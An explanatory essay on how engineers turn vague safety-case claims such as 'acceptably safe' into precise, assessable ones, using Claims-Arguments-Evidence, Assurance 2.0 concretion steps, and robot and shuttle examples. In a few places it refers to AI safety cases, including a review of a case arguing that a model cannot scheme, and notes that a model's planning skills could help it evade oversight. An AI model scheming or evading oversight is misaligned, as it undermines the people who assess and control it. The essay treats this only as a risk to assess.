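# Narrowing vague safety claims into precise, assessable ones

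## What is a safety case, and why is its top claim vague?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The organisation responsible for the system prepares it, and a regulator or certifying body often reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. A common definition, from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual, ASEMS, repeats this definition. The argument covers only the stated application and environment, so a case for a forklift in a warehouse supports no conclusion about the same forklift on a public road.

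The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings later adopted them. Since 2024, developers and government researchers working on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have adopted them too. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" when the property in question may be something other than safety, such as security.

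Older approaches to assurance rely on standards, which essentially list the evidence a developer must produce. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report in NASA's archive, the main thing assurance cases add is an explicit argument. Evidence is rarely enough without one, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, using aircraft as an example. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of a type, which means no more than about one per billion hours of flight. If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same number of hours again without failing is only about 50%. The developer would therefore need about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years, and even a thousand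 copies running side by side would need more than a century. Regulators do certify aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions, because engineers have other grounds for believing that the design contains few serious faults or none. The safety case sets out those grounds and explains how the tests add to them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the London consultancy Adelard developed. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. Adelard's examples range from "Unit testing is complete" to "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". Evidence, such as test results, design reviews or operating records, supports a claim. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims (subclaims),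 justifies the claim above. Together these form a tree, with evidence at the bottom and a single top claim that everything else is meant to support.

The NASA engineer C. Michael Holloway (2020), in *Understanding Assurance Cases*, a set of tutorials, teaches the idea with a domestic example. A teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants an assurance case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. Four subclaims support it:

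- Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving.
- Tim has not been in an accident.
- Tim has a reputation for driving safely.
- Nothing is happening in Tim's life that might make him drive less safely than usual.

The evidence might be Tim's licence, his insurance record and a conversation with his parents. The argument is the reason for thinking these four points together make Tim a safe driver. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) find the four points reasonable but ask whether they are the most important ones and whether they are enough. A careful father would also want to know how often young men crash, and in what circumstances.

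The top claim is vague, however good the points beneath it are. "Tim is a safe driver" doesn't specify which roads, which car or what time of night the father has in mind, or how much risk he is prepared to accept. Two parents could have the same correct facts about Tim's licence and clean record and still disagree about whether he is safe.

### Why top claims start out vague

Industrial safety cases have the same weakness. Their top claim is often that the system is "acceptably", "adequately" or "tolerably" safe, and developers have understandable reasons for wording it so vaguely.

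The top claim is vague partly because the case has to support a general decision. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two audiences. The developers use the case to explore every aspect of the system, while the evaluators use it to decide whether to allow deployment, and they need to understand the underlying reasons without redoing the developers' work. The evaluators, like the public, want to know whether the system is safe. A top claim about the failure rate of a braking controller would be much easier to check, but the evaluators would then have to work out for themselves whether that rate justifies approval. ASEMS accordingly lists agreement on "the validity of the claim of tolerable safety" among the purposes of a safety case.

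The word "safe" also combines facts with a judgement. Under the ministry's guidance, developers must show that all identified risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would take disproportionate effort. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick and how many people the leak would injure, but they cannot measure whether that number of injuries is tolerable. According to the guidance, defence decisions often call for value judgements. Some developers prefer to leave such judgements to others. Google DeepMind has written that society should decide whether a given harm is "severe". In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a case whose top claim depends on that word. They replied that, until society agrees on a meaning, the developer has to make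 clear what scale of harm the case covers, because outsiders cannot otherwise review it.

The top claim is also vague because work on a safety case starts early. The ministry expects it to begin at the concept stage, when the project is still setting its requirements, and warns that early versions will rest on assumptions because no trial results exist yet. Nobody has a full list of hazards at that stage either. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) found a more serious form of the problem when they studied an experimental self-driving vehicle in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*. Teams in that industry typically build a platform to try out technologies and develop it step by step into a product. They argue that nobody can assess how far to trust the product, or what its risks are, until someone describes what it will be for. A vehicle that becomes a key part of a city's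 transport system has to meet much heavier demands than one on trial, so a precise claim drafted for the trial could turn out to cover the wrong use.

Only the last of these reasons is temporary. By the time a regulator has to decide, the developers should know the intended use and the main hazards, so they can no longer say it is too early to be specific. But they still have to answer a general question, and doing so still involves judgement, which is why "acceptably safe" tends to remain in finished cases.

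Bloomfield and colleagues observe that in practice top claims such as "the system is adequately secure" are too vague, or that evidence does not directly support or refute them. A claim can have either problem without the other. "This aircraft type will suffer no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours" is precise, yet no feasible amount of testing could confirm it directly. Engineers can observe properties such as the percentage of objects that a vision system identifies correctly in a test, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that these are generally far removed from the property people care about, such as the safety of an autonomous car. Making the top claim more precise does not by itself let evidence support or refute it directly. The remedy for both problems is to add subclaims below the top claim until evidence can directly support or refute the lowest ones.

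### Assurance 2.0

The most detailed rules for building those layers of subclaims come from Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard and a researcher at City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California. They presented their approach as a manifesto in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). They had seen existing assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning, and they knew that many engineers considered assurance slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation. Perhaps surprisingly, they proposed to address both problems by making the cases more rigorous.

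Assurance 2.0 keeps the tree of claims, arguments and evidence but allows only five kinds of argument step. The five go back to *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, in which Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived a set of standard steps by analysing the structure of real cases. The right-hand column below applies each step to Tim.

| Step | What it does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives some part of a claim a more precise definition | "Tim is a safe driver" becomes a claim about one trip, in one car, with a stated limit on risk |
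| Substitution | Supports a claim about one property or object with a claim about another | Tim's record and reputation stand in for how he will drive |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Separate claims cover the driver, the car and the route |
| Calculation | Computes or proves a value in the claim | The risk of the trip follows from the risk per mile and the distance |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence to a claim that it directly supports | The licensing record supports "Tim holds a valid licence" |

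Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. Most steps are deductive only if the developer adds a condition, which they call a side-claim. If a developer argues that a system is safe because it is safe against each hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete and that the argument also covers hazards in combination. In the driving example, the side-claim would be that the father's four points include everything that affects Tim's safety. Once written out, that is plainly doubtful, and the rule is largely meant to expose such doubts. When subclaims only suggest the claim above them, a gap in the reasoning can go unnoticed, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

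Some steps need more technical justification than fits comfortably in the argument. A developer can justify these steps by referring to a theory, a self-contained technical account kept outside the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a "theory of driving safety by young men" that specialists would write and review. The father's case would then need to show only that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim, and other parents could reuse the theory.

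A defeater is a specific doubt or counterclaim about a particular point in the argument, such as that Tim has never driven in snow. The developers may show that it is mistaken, or they may change the system or the case to address it. Until they resolve it, the claim it challenges does not count as established. Some doubts cannot be fully resolved. For example, engineers may design a system to survive any two faults, with good reason to think that two is enough for any expected mission, and still be unable to rule out a third. They can then estimate how likely a third fault is and how much damage it would do, and accept the residual risk, provided they do so knowingly and record the decision in the case.

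A finished safety case should be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge meaning that its support is so strong that no credible new information would change the decision. Doubts may remain, as long as the developers have identified them and are confident that they would not change the outcome.

That standard requires precise wording. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in their two-page summary *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, define claims as "precise and meaningful statements about system and environment". They treat a completed argument as an informal logical proof, and a proof works only if each term keeps its meaning from one step to the next. In their experience, many assurance arguments use everyday words inconsistently from claim to claim. If "safe" means "causes no fatal accident" in the top claim and "complies with the design standard" three levels down, the argument will look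 complete, but its evidence will support a different conclusion from the top claim.

Developers can meet the requirement and still keep the general claim that the regulator wants to see. A typical Assurance 2.0 case has general claims at the top and concretion steps directly beneath them that state precise versions of those claims. The rest of the argument must support the precise versions.

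## What must a safety claim state to be assessable?

An assessor can test a claim only if its wording specifies in advance what would make it false. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint vocabulary from three international standards bodies, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits. The statement also gives the conditions under which it applies, how long it applies, and limits on the uncertainty about that result.

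Safety engineers have a similar list for top claims. Bloomfield and Chozos set out what such a claim should contain in their 2020 guide, "CAE mini-guide 3: CAE Top-level claim", which draws on experience in several safety-critical industries. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues checked the case against this guide. They looked for the decision the case supports, the system, the property, the criterion for accepting that property, the environment, and the period of validity.

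### The six parts of a claim

An office robot that delivers small packages makes a convenient example. It comes from Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which the University of York publishes. "The robot is acceptably safe" gives an assessor almost nothing to check. A fuller version, with invented details, might read:

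"During its first year of service, robot R will cause injuries that need medical treatment at a rate of no more than one per 100,000 deliveries when it runs software version 4, is loaded by a trained operator, and operates on the ground floor of building B during office hours."

This covers five of the six parts. The sixth, the decision, would normally appear in the introduction to the case. Suppose the building's managers are deciding whether the robot may work without an attendant. An assessor needs to know this to judge how much evidence to demand, because a trial with an attendant walking behind the robot would need much less. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, lists decisions that a case may inform, including whether to accept a design concept, deploy a system, collect more evidence or retire the system. Barrett and colleagues add that reviewers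 need to know which share of the total risk the case covers and how it fits with any other cases. If a separate case deals with hackers taking over the robot, someone has to check that no hazard is missing from both.

A safety claim must state the boundary of the system it covers. Otherwise the assessor cannot tell whether the system tested is the one that will go into service, or which failures count against the claim. Hawkins and colleagues specify that their robot cannot load or unload itself, so its safety depends partly on a person, and they want the division of responsibility written down. Without that, it may be unclear whether a badly stacked package that falls on someone's foot is the robot's failure or the operator's. Where several systems work together, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests arguing that one is safe given that another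 is in a certain configuration. The boundary is harder to see with AI, because "the model" may mean only the trained network, or also the software that lets it use tools, its long-term memory and the filters around it.

The same physical object can be part of different systems. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) describes a self-driving vehicle first as one participant in a transport service and then as a product with a life cycle from development to decommissioning. Each description has its own defined terms and argument structure.

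The property determines which outcomes count as failures. MISRA's suggested top claims and the robot claim above both concern harm to people, so a robot that regularly wrecked expensive equipment but hurt no one would still satisfy the robot claim. Medical safety cases usually refer to specific patient outcomes, and automotive ones to scales of injury severity. If a claim doesn't specify which outcomes count, an assessor who found that the system had done damage could not say whether this refuted the claim.

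The acceptability criterion states how much of that outcome is too much. Without it, an assessor who knew the robot's exact injury rate would still have no basis for passing or failing the robot. SCSC asks for a justified criterion for the system's performance and another for the confidence that people can place in it. The robot claim includes only the first. Suppose the robot completes 100,000 deliveries without injuring anyone. If injuries occur independently, a robot with twice the permitted injury rate would have about a 14% chance of the same result. To be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, the managers would need roughly 300,000 deliveries without an injury. Two assessors with the same test results could therefore reach opposite verdicts unless the claim, or something attached to it, specifies the required level of confidence.

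A safety claim must state the operating environment so that an assessor can judge whether the evidence is relevant. Tests in an empty warehouse are weak evidence of safety in a crowded corridor, and SCSC expects developers to justify any difference between the conditions under which the evidence was gathered and those in the claim. For AI systems, the environment includes who uses the system, for what tasks and under what oversight. Barrett and colleagues could not tell, for example, whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google.

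Finally, the claim needs a period of validity. Otherwise, it is unclear whether an approval for version 4 of the software also applies to version 5. Adelard's *ASCAD manual* defines a safety case as covering the system's whole lifetime, which is a demanding standard for a product that its makers keep changing. An expiry date alone is not enough, because something may make the claim false before that date. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to name the events that would force a reassessment, such as a model update, a sudden jump in capability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. Naming these events matters most for claims that a model is unable to do something dangerous, because the planning skills that would help it evade oversight also make it more useful, so its developer is probably working to improve them.

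### Five types of claim and what they omit

Claims about AI systems tend to omit some of these parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and sorted the claims into types. The table gives a lightly shortened example of each type and adds what an assessor would still have to ask.

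| Type | Example | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | System X is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved business environments | Which harms count, and how much harm is acceptable |
| Marginal | System X is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks | Whether the previous version was safe enough, and which benchmarks are relevant |
| Constrained | System X is safe with text-only inputs from internal sources when authorised employees use it | What "safe" means, and what happens if an employee pastes in text from outside |
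| Capability-limited | System X cannot connect to external databases or the internet | Whether it could do serious harm without a connection |
| Threshold-based | A risk analysis shows that the risk from System X is within tolerable bounds | What the bounds are |

The last example is odd, since a threshold-based claim should at least contain a threshold. Lee and colleagues list threshold-based claims among their groups of claims but develop the type only as a kind of argument, and the example comes from that discussion.

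The types are meant to overlap, and the table shows why a developer would want to combine them. A constrained claim describes the environment, a marginal claim offers a criterion, and a capability-limited claim replaces "safe" with a property that is easier to check. None of the five examples includes a period for which the claim holds.

Capability-limited claims come in two forms that need different evidence. Some depend on external controls, such as a blocked network connection, which an assessor can inspect. Others depend on the model itself, such as a learned refusal of certain requests, which an assessor would have to test by trying to make the model misbehave. Retraining might remove a learned refusal but would leave the blocked connection in place.

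In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, comparative claims often relied on a baseline without stating whether anyone had shown it to be safe, and without giving a numerical threshold. At most about a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment. The review therefore proposes templates that require developers to state any comparator or threshold they use and which updates would trigger a new check.

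### Where the definitions go

A claim that defined every term in full would be unreadable, so developers usually put some of the detail elsewhere. In CAE they can put it in a side-claim, which needs support like any other claim. *Understanding, assessing and justifying I&C systems*, a paper on instrumentation and control, calls any claim that developers assert without justification an assumption. If the robot's developers add the side-claim "only trained operators load the robot" without evidence, an assessor can see that support is missing.

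The other main notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), handles definitions differently. Its diagrams show claims as "goals", the reasoning that breaks them down as "strategies" and the evidence as "solutions". One kind of arrow links a goal to whatever supports it. Another kind links it to boxes containing context, assumptions or justifications, which show how a reader should interpret the goal.

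According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part of the standard that covers the structure of assurance cases, context can consist of definitions, basic assumptions or references to other documents. One example is the definition of "tolerability targets" for each hazard. The context can therefore contain the whole acceptability criterion, while the claim still reads only "the risk from each hazard is tolerable". Keeping definitions in the context makes the diagram easier to read, but the standard also lists the scope and relevance of context among the sources of uncertainty in an argument.

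GSN leaves the scope and effect of a context box to expert judgement, as Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. Suppose the goal is "the robot is acceptably safe in building B" and an attached box reads "no children present". One assessor may read the box as a limit on the claim, which would then not cover days when staff bring their children to work. Another may read it as a statement that children never enter the building. The first should ask who will switch the robot off when a child arrives, and the second should ask for visitor records. The diagram does not require the developers to answer either question, so they can exclude a difficult situation just by adding a context box.

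Herd and colleagues propose treating a goal with an attached assumption as an explicitly conditional claim: "the robot is acceptably safe, given that no children are present". Everything beneath the goal then supports only the conditional version. The condition either stays attached to each claim further up the argument, where readers can see it, or the developers remove it by calculation. In ordinary probabilities, with G for the goal and A for the assumption, the calculation is:

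P(G) = P(G given A) × P(A) + P(G given not A) × P(not A)

If the developers are 99% confident that the robot is safe without children, 60% confident that it is safe with them, and 90% confident that no children will be present, their overall confidence is about 95%. Herd and colleagues use a more elaborate system called subjective logic, which divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty to distinguish missing evidence from evidence against a claim. With either method, the developers have to estimate what happens when the assumption fails, which they could have avoided by only stating the assumption.

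The proposal covers assumptions, which are true or false. It helps less with definitions. "Office hours means 9 a.m. to 5 p.m." cannot be false in the same way, but it is a poor definition if the cleaners arrive at 4 p.m. and the developers never considered them. So developers also need to argue that their definitions are adequate.

### Defining and validating an operating context

Hawkins and colleagues require such an argument for the environment of an autonomous system. They keep GSN's context boxes but mark the important ones with a black square, called an assurance claim point. At each of these points, developers must add a further argument with its own evidence. The box describing the operating context has one. So does the box defining "sufficiently safe", although the guidance assumes an acceptable definition already exists.

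The developers first state what the system does by itself and what it leaves to people. They then write an operational domain model, which records their assumptions about when, where and in what conditions the system will operate. The car industry usually calls this an "operational design domain".

Choosing the level of detail is one of the main difficulties. A model for the office robot should specify what walls and doors are made of, because some sensors, such as lidar, cannot detect translucent ones. For a driverless shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse a category, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But every extra distinction multiplies the combinations that engineers have to analyse, and too many would make the analysis unmanageable.

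Next the developers describe operating scenarios, which are sequences of events within the domain. In one, the robot and a member of staff approach the same corner of a corridor from opposite directions. In an open setting such as a city street, nobody could describe every scenario in detail. A missed scenario is especially dangerous because the developers claim that the system is safe throughout the domain, but they have neither assessed that scenario nor put protections in place for it.

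The developers then have to validate both descriptions. For the scenarios, Hawkins and colleagues suggest review by experienced people from a range of backgrounds, simulations to help them picture what will happen, and comparison with data from systems already in operation. The results support three claims: that the domain model includes every feature that could affect safety, that it describes each in enough detail, and that the developers have identified all the relevant scenarios. An assessor can challenge each claim with a counterexample, such as a glass door that the model omits. Proving the claims is much harder, because reviewers may overlook the same things the developers did, and the first robot of its kind has little field data to compare against.

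The guidance also stops developers from using the boundary to avoid addressing a hazard. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, which it divides into claims about operation inside and outside the defined context. The second claim covers both planned handovers to a human operator and accidental departures from the domain. To support it, developers must show that the system detects when it is crossing the boundary, that the transition is safe, and that there is a strategy for minimising risk outside the domain. For example, the office robot's safety case must cover what the robot does if it rolls through an open fire door into the car park.

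## How is a vague claim replaced by a precise one?

After writing a claim with all six parts, a developer still has to show that a system which meets it is acceptably safe. For example, they have to argue that a robot which causes no more than one injury per 100,000 deliveries is acceptably safe. In Assurance 2.0, developers do this with a concretion step.

Concretion, like the other four steps, comes from Bloomfield and Netkachova's 2014 paper. They expected a standard set of steps to simplify the structure of cases and give developers reusable parts, and they thought it might also make claims more precise. Concretion can apply to any part of a claim, such as the property or the environment. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) gives the examples of replacing the claim that a system is "safe" with one about the probability of particular losses or failures,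 and replacing "secure" with "secure against these specific threats".

### How concretion differs from decomposition

Concretion is easy to confuse with decomposition because both support a general claim with something more specific. Developers who decompose a claim divide it into parts and have to support all of them, while those who use concretion choose one interpretation of the claim and support only that.

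The developers of a driverless shuttle bus might claim that it is acceptably safe. If they decompose the claim by lighting conditions, they need evidence for both "acceptably safe in daylight" and "acceptably safe after dark". If they instead use concretion to narrow the claim to daylight, the main argument no longer covers the night, so they have to explain in the side-claim why the night doesn't matter, perhaps because the service stops before sunset.

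Decomposition and concretion also go wrong in different ways. Rushby points out that showing an aircraft's wheels, rudder and other parts are each safe does not show that the aircraft is safe. The side-claim of a decomposition therefore has to justify the inference from parts to whole, and show that no parts are missing. With concretion, the danger is that the developers have chosen the wrong reading of the vague claim.

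The boundary between the two is blurred in a case for an electricity grid. In *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability* (2015), Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues studied Nordic32, a reference design for a transmission network with 32 substations. Their top claim was that the network has its critical reliability properties. They considered this too general to argue for convincingly, because cyber-attacks can threaten a grid in many ways. They used concretion to narrow the claim to "under specific design basis attacks", meaning the attacks, listed in a separate document, that the network is supposed to withstand. The side-claim was that the listed attacks adequately represent the possible ones.

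The side-claim meant extra work for Netkachova and colleagues, who had to review outside sources to justify their choice of attack scenarios because they had come up with some of them themselves. They simulated only one type of attack, through a substation's firewall. That was enough to demonstrate the method, but in a real case it would leave the side-claim with very little support. They accept that their conclusion holds only for the attacks they considered.

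"Critical reliability properties" is also vague, and they made it precise further down by decomposing it into two subclaims. The first was that lost power does not exceed 20% of the network's nominal capacity, and the second was that each consumer has a supply at least 99% of the time. They applied the 99% to individual consumers because an average could hide some who were permanently cut off. The decomposition's side-claim states that power and availability are the critical properties, and a set of consumer requirements supports it. But a 99% supply allows each consumer about 88 hours a year without electricity, and nothing in the side-claim justifies this. If the team had introduced the figure in a concretion step, they would have had to justify it.

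### The logic of the step

For a concretion step to be sound, Bloomfield and Rushby require the following:

(side-claim AND precise claim) implies vague claim

If the side-claim and the precise claim are both true, the vague claim must be true too. Logically, the side-claim is just another subclaim. If it is false, the developers have not established the vague claim, however good their evidence for the precise one.

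In concretion, the precise claim and the side-claim must together imply the vague claim. An acceptably safe shuttle must have working brakes, so "the brakes work" can be mistaken for a precise version of "the shuttle is acceptably safe". But a shuttle with excellent brakes and a faulty camera may still run someone over. Developers can check a step by trying to describe a situation in which the precise claim and the side-claim are both true and the shuttle is still not acceptably safe. If they can, the step fails.

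Developers could pass this check by making the precise claim very strong. "The shuttle never injures anyone" needs little support from a side-claim, but no feasible evidence could establish it. A weaker claim is easier to establish, but developers then need a stronger side-claim to justify replacing the vague claim with it.

At the extreme, the side-claim could read "if the precise claim is true, then the shuttle is acceptably safe". Adding that sentence makes any concretion step deductive, even a bad one. Deductive form alone is therefore worth very little, and the quality of the step depends on how well the developers support the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers give the side-claim its own argument, develop it as a separate case, or leave it as an explicit assumption. Anyone who disagrees with it can attach a defeater to it.

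Without its side-claim, a concretion step only changes the wording of a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which uses the same five steps, often omits side-claims from its outlines to save space, but it warns that a real case would have to state and justify them.

### Building the shuttle claim

Suppose the shuttle's developers want to end up with this claim, in which all the figures are invented:

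"The shuttle injures a person in a collision less than once per million km on route R, at up to 25 km/h, in daylight without ice, during the first 12 months."

They can get there from "the shuttle is acceptably safe" in six changes, each with its own side-claim.

| Change | Side-claim it needs |
|---|---|
| "Acceptably safe" becomes "injures people in collisions at an acceptably low rate" | Collisions are the only harm from the shuttle that matters for this decision |
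| "At an acceptably low rate" becomes "less than once per million km" | Any rate below one injury per million km is acceptable for this service |
| Add "on route R" | The shuttle will not run anywhere else |
| Add "at up to 25 km/h" | The shuttle cannot go faster than 25 km/h on this route |
| Add "in daylight without ice" | The operator will always stop the service before dark and before ice forms |
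| Add "during the first 12 months" | The shuttle will not run on this approval after 12 months |

To support the number, the side-claim should specify the size of the fleet, because a town council might accept the rate for one shuttle and reject it for fifty. A single shuttle that drives 100 km a day covers 36,500 km a year, so at the limit it would injure someone about once in 27 years. Fifty such shuttles would injure nearly two people a year at the same rate per kilometre. The side-claim should also address severity, because the precise claim doesn't distinguish a bruised arm from a death. Anyone who accepts the side-claim as written accepts the rate even if every injury is fatal.

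The precise claim covers only driving at up to 25 km/h. If the speed limiter fails on a hill and the shuttle hits and injures a pedestrian at 40 km/h, the injury does not count against the claim. The developers therefore need strong evidence for the side-claim that the shuttle cannot exceed 25 km/h. Alternatively, they could describe the limiter as part of the system and claim that "the shuttle, fitted with a limiter set to 25 km/h, injures a person in a collision less than once per million km". The collision at 40 km/h would then count, and the evidence for the injury rate would have to account for limiter failures.

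Meeting the condition about daylight and ice depends on people. Suppose the operator reacts slowly to the weather, so that 1% of the shuttle's distance falls outside the stated conditions. Suppose also that the injury rate is just under the limit inside those conditions and a hundred times higher outside them. The overall rate would then be about two injuries per million km, twice the limit, even though the precise claim would still be true. The developers would therefore have to support the word "always" in the side-claim with something firmer than an instruction in the operator's manual, such as a temperature sensor that stops the shuttle from starting.

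The side-claims about the route, speed, weather and period concern facts that engineers or managers can arrange and an assessor can inspect. The side-claim about the injury rate is a judgement about what people should accept. The one about collisions combines the two, since it depends on which other harms the shuttle could cause and whether they are serious enough to matter.

Developers could combine all six changes into one step with one long side-claim, but separate steps let a reviewer accept the side-claim about the route and challenge the one about the rate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest two rough ways to estimate confidence in a claim from confidence in everything beneath it. One is to multiply the probabilities. The other, which is more cautious, is to add up the doubts, where 95% confidence counts as a doubt of 5%. If the shuttle's developers are 95% confident in the precise claim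 and in each of the six side-claims, multiplication gives about 70% confidence that the shuttle is acceptably safe, and adding the doubts gives 65%. Combining the side-claims wouldn't make the argument any stronger, because the same doubts would remain and be harder to see.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such estimates are so conservative that the numbers may be of little direct use. The calculation still shows how much a single weak side-claim matters. If the developers are 95% confident in the precise claim but only 80% confident that their reading of "acceptably safe" is adequate, their overall confidence is 76% by multiplication and 75% by adding the doubts. Perfect knowledge of the injury rate would raise it only to 80%, and spending money on more test driving would not raise it further.

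### When the precise claim is too weak

Suppose a reviewer of the shuttle's case points out that the shuttle may brake hard to avoid a cyclist, and that a standing passenger could fall and break a wrist. That injury would not involve a collision, so it would not count against the precise claim. The side-claim that collisions are the only relevant harm is therefore false, and the precise claim cannot replace the vague one.

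A concretion step has room for only one subclaim, so the developers can't add one about falls beside it, as they could in a decomposition. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to repair such a step. The developers can add the missing claim below the original argument or above it.

The shuttle's developers could include injuries from braking by strengthening the precise claim to "injures a person, in a collision or through its own braking, less than once per million km". They would then split this into a claim about collisions and a claim about falls. The two kinds of injury share one limit, much as in an example of Rushby's, where a system meets a 10-millisecond deadline because its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. If the developers allow 0.4 injuries from falls per million km, they have to show that collisions cause fewer than 0.6. They collected their existing evidence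 about collisions to support a limit of one, so it may not be good enough.

To add the claim above, the developers would decompose the top claim directly into the subclaims "acceptably safe as regards collisions" and "acceptably safe as regards falls on board". The existing argument stays unchanged, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider a possible advantage. But the developers have to recognise that it now supports only a weakened form of the original claim. They also have to consider the two risks together, because each might be acceptable alone at 0.9 injuries per million km while the total of 1.8 is too high. The new step therefore needs a side-claim about the combined risk.

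If the developers cannot support a claim about falls, they could narrow the top claim to "acceptably safe as regards collisions". That would be honest, but the regulator would need more to approve the shuttle. It would be much worse to keep the original top claim above an argument that supports only the weaker one. Software that draws the argument can check that the claims connect properly, but Bloomfield and Rushby leave it to human reviewers to judge whether each justification establishes the claim above it.

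### Does a definition need a deductive argument?

The demand for deductive steps is controversial among safety engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that every step which falls short of deduction contains "an anonymous doubt": either the step is fallacious or something is missing. They call the missing element M:

(side-claim AND M AND precise claim) implies vague claim

The developers presumably don't know what M is, or they would have included it, but they can still show where they think it belongs. The side-claim, the precise claim, or both may be too weak. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather see an unsupported claim labelled "something missing here" than a step marked as suggestive, because a reviewer can then see the doubt and work on it. They don't promise certainty, since the argument's premises need only be plausible and its conclusion is no more certain than those premises.

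Researchers at the University of York follow a different tradition. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that evidence makes their claims probable without proving them. Hawkins traces this view to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who proposed a general model of argument in the 1950s. In Toulmin's model, a warrant is the reason for moving from data to a claim. The arguer can add backing for the warrant, rebuttals that list exceptions, and a qualifier such as "probably". According to Rushby, CAE's side-claim, formerly called a side-warrant, also comes from Toulmin. In both traditions, developers therefore give a reason for inferring the claim from its subclaims, but the traditions differ on whether the subclaims and that reason together must prove the claim.

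Hawkins's main example makes the vague term precise with a definition, not an argument step. The top claim is that an insulin infusion pump is "adequately safe for routine use". A context box defines "adequately safe" to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The next step in the argument covers the hazards, which are dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. Because the two phrases mean the same thing by definition, no step is needed to infer one from the other, deductively or otherwise.

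Developers could still defend the definition at one of York's assurance claim points. Rushby rejected that idea in 2015, arguing that a definition only gives the meaning of a term and so cannot be right or wrong. He was following Patrick Graydon of NASA, who proposed treating context boxes as "explications", so that readers mentally replace each defined term with its definition wherever it appears. Yet Rushby's report also presents concretion, in which developers replace "safe" with a claim about probabilities and record the conditions that make the replacement sound. The same rewording would therefore be open to challenge in an argument step but not in a context box. A context box is enough for a word like "route", but "acceptably safe" is better handled in an argument step, because the regulator and the public already mean something by the phrase and the developers' definition may not match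 it.

The term "explication" comes from philosophy, where Rudolf Carnap used it in 1950 for replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use in its place, as they replaced "warm" with temperature. Carnap thought the new concept could be judged only as satisfactory or not, rather than as correct, and by satisfactory he meant similar enough to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that an exact substitute doesn't help someone who is puzzled about the everyday concept, because it changes the subject. A passenger who asks whether the shuttle is safe, and hears about injuries per million km, could make the same complaint. Concretion partly answers it, because the developers keep the passenger's word in the top claim and have to argue in the side-claim that the injury rate is an adequate reading of it for this decision. This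 turns Carnap's question of whether a definition is satisfactory into a claim that a reviewer can challenge. Developers who just put the definition in a context box, without arguing for it, leave Strawson's objection unanswered.

The deductive approach seems better for a step that interprets a word, though it is less decisive than it sounds. Hawkins is right that tests make a low injury rate probable without proving it. But suppose the developers said that a rate below one per million km makes it 90% likely that the shuttle is acceptably safe. Some of the remaining 10% might be doubt about facts, such as whether there is a kind of harm nobody has thought of, and a side-claim about other harms can cover that. The rest would have to be doubt about whether the rate is acceptable, which more driving would not reduce. The side-claim "any rate below one injury per million km is acceptable for this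 service" states that judgment explicitly, so people can accept or reject it. With an inductive step, they could approve the case without noticing that they had judged the rate acceptable.

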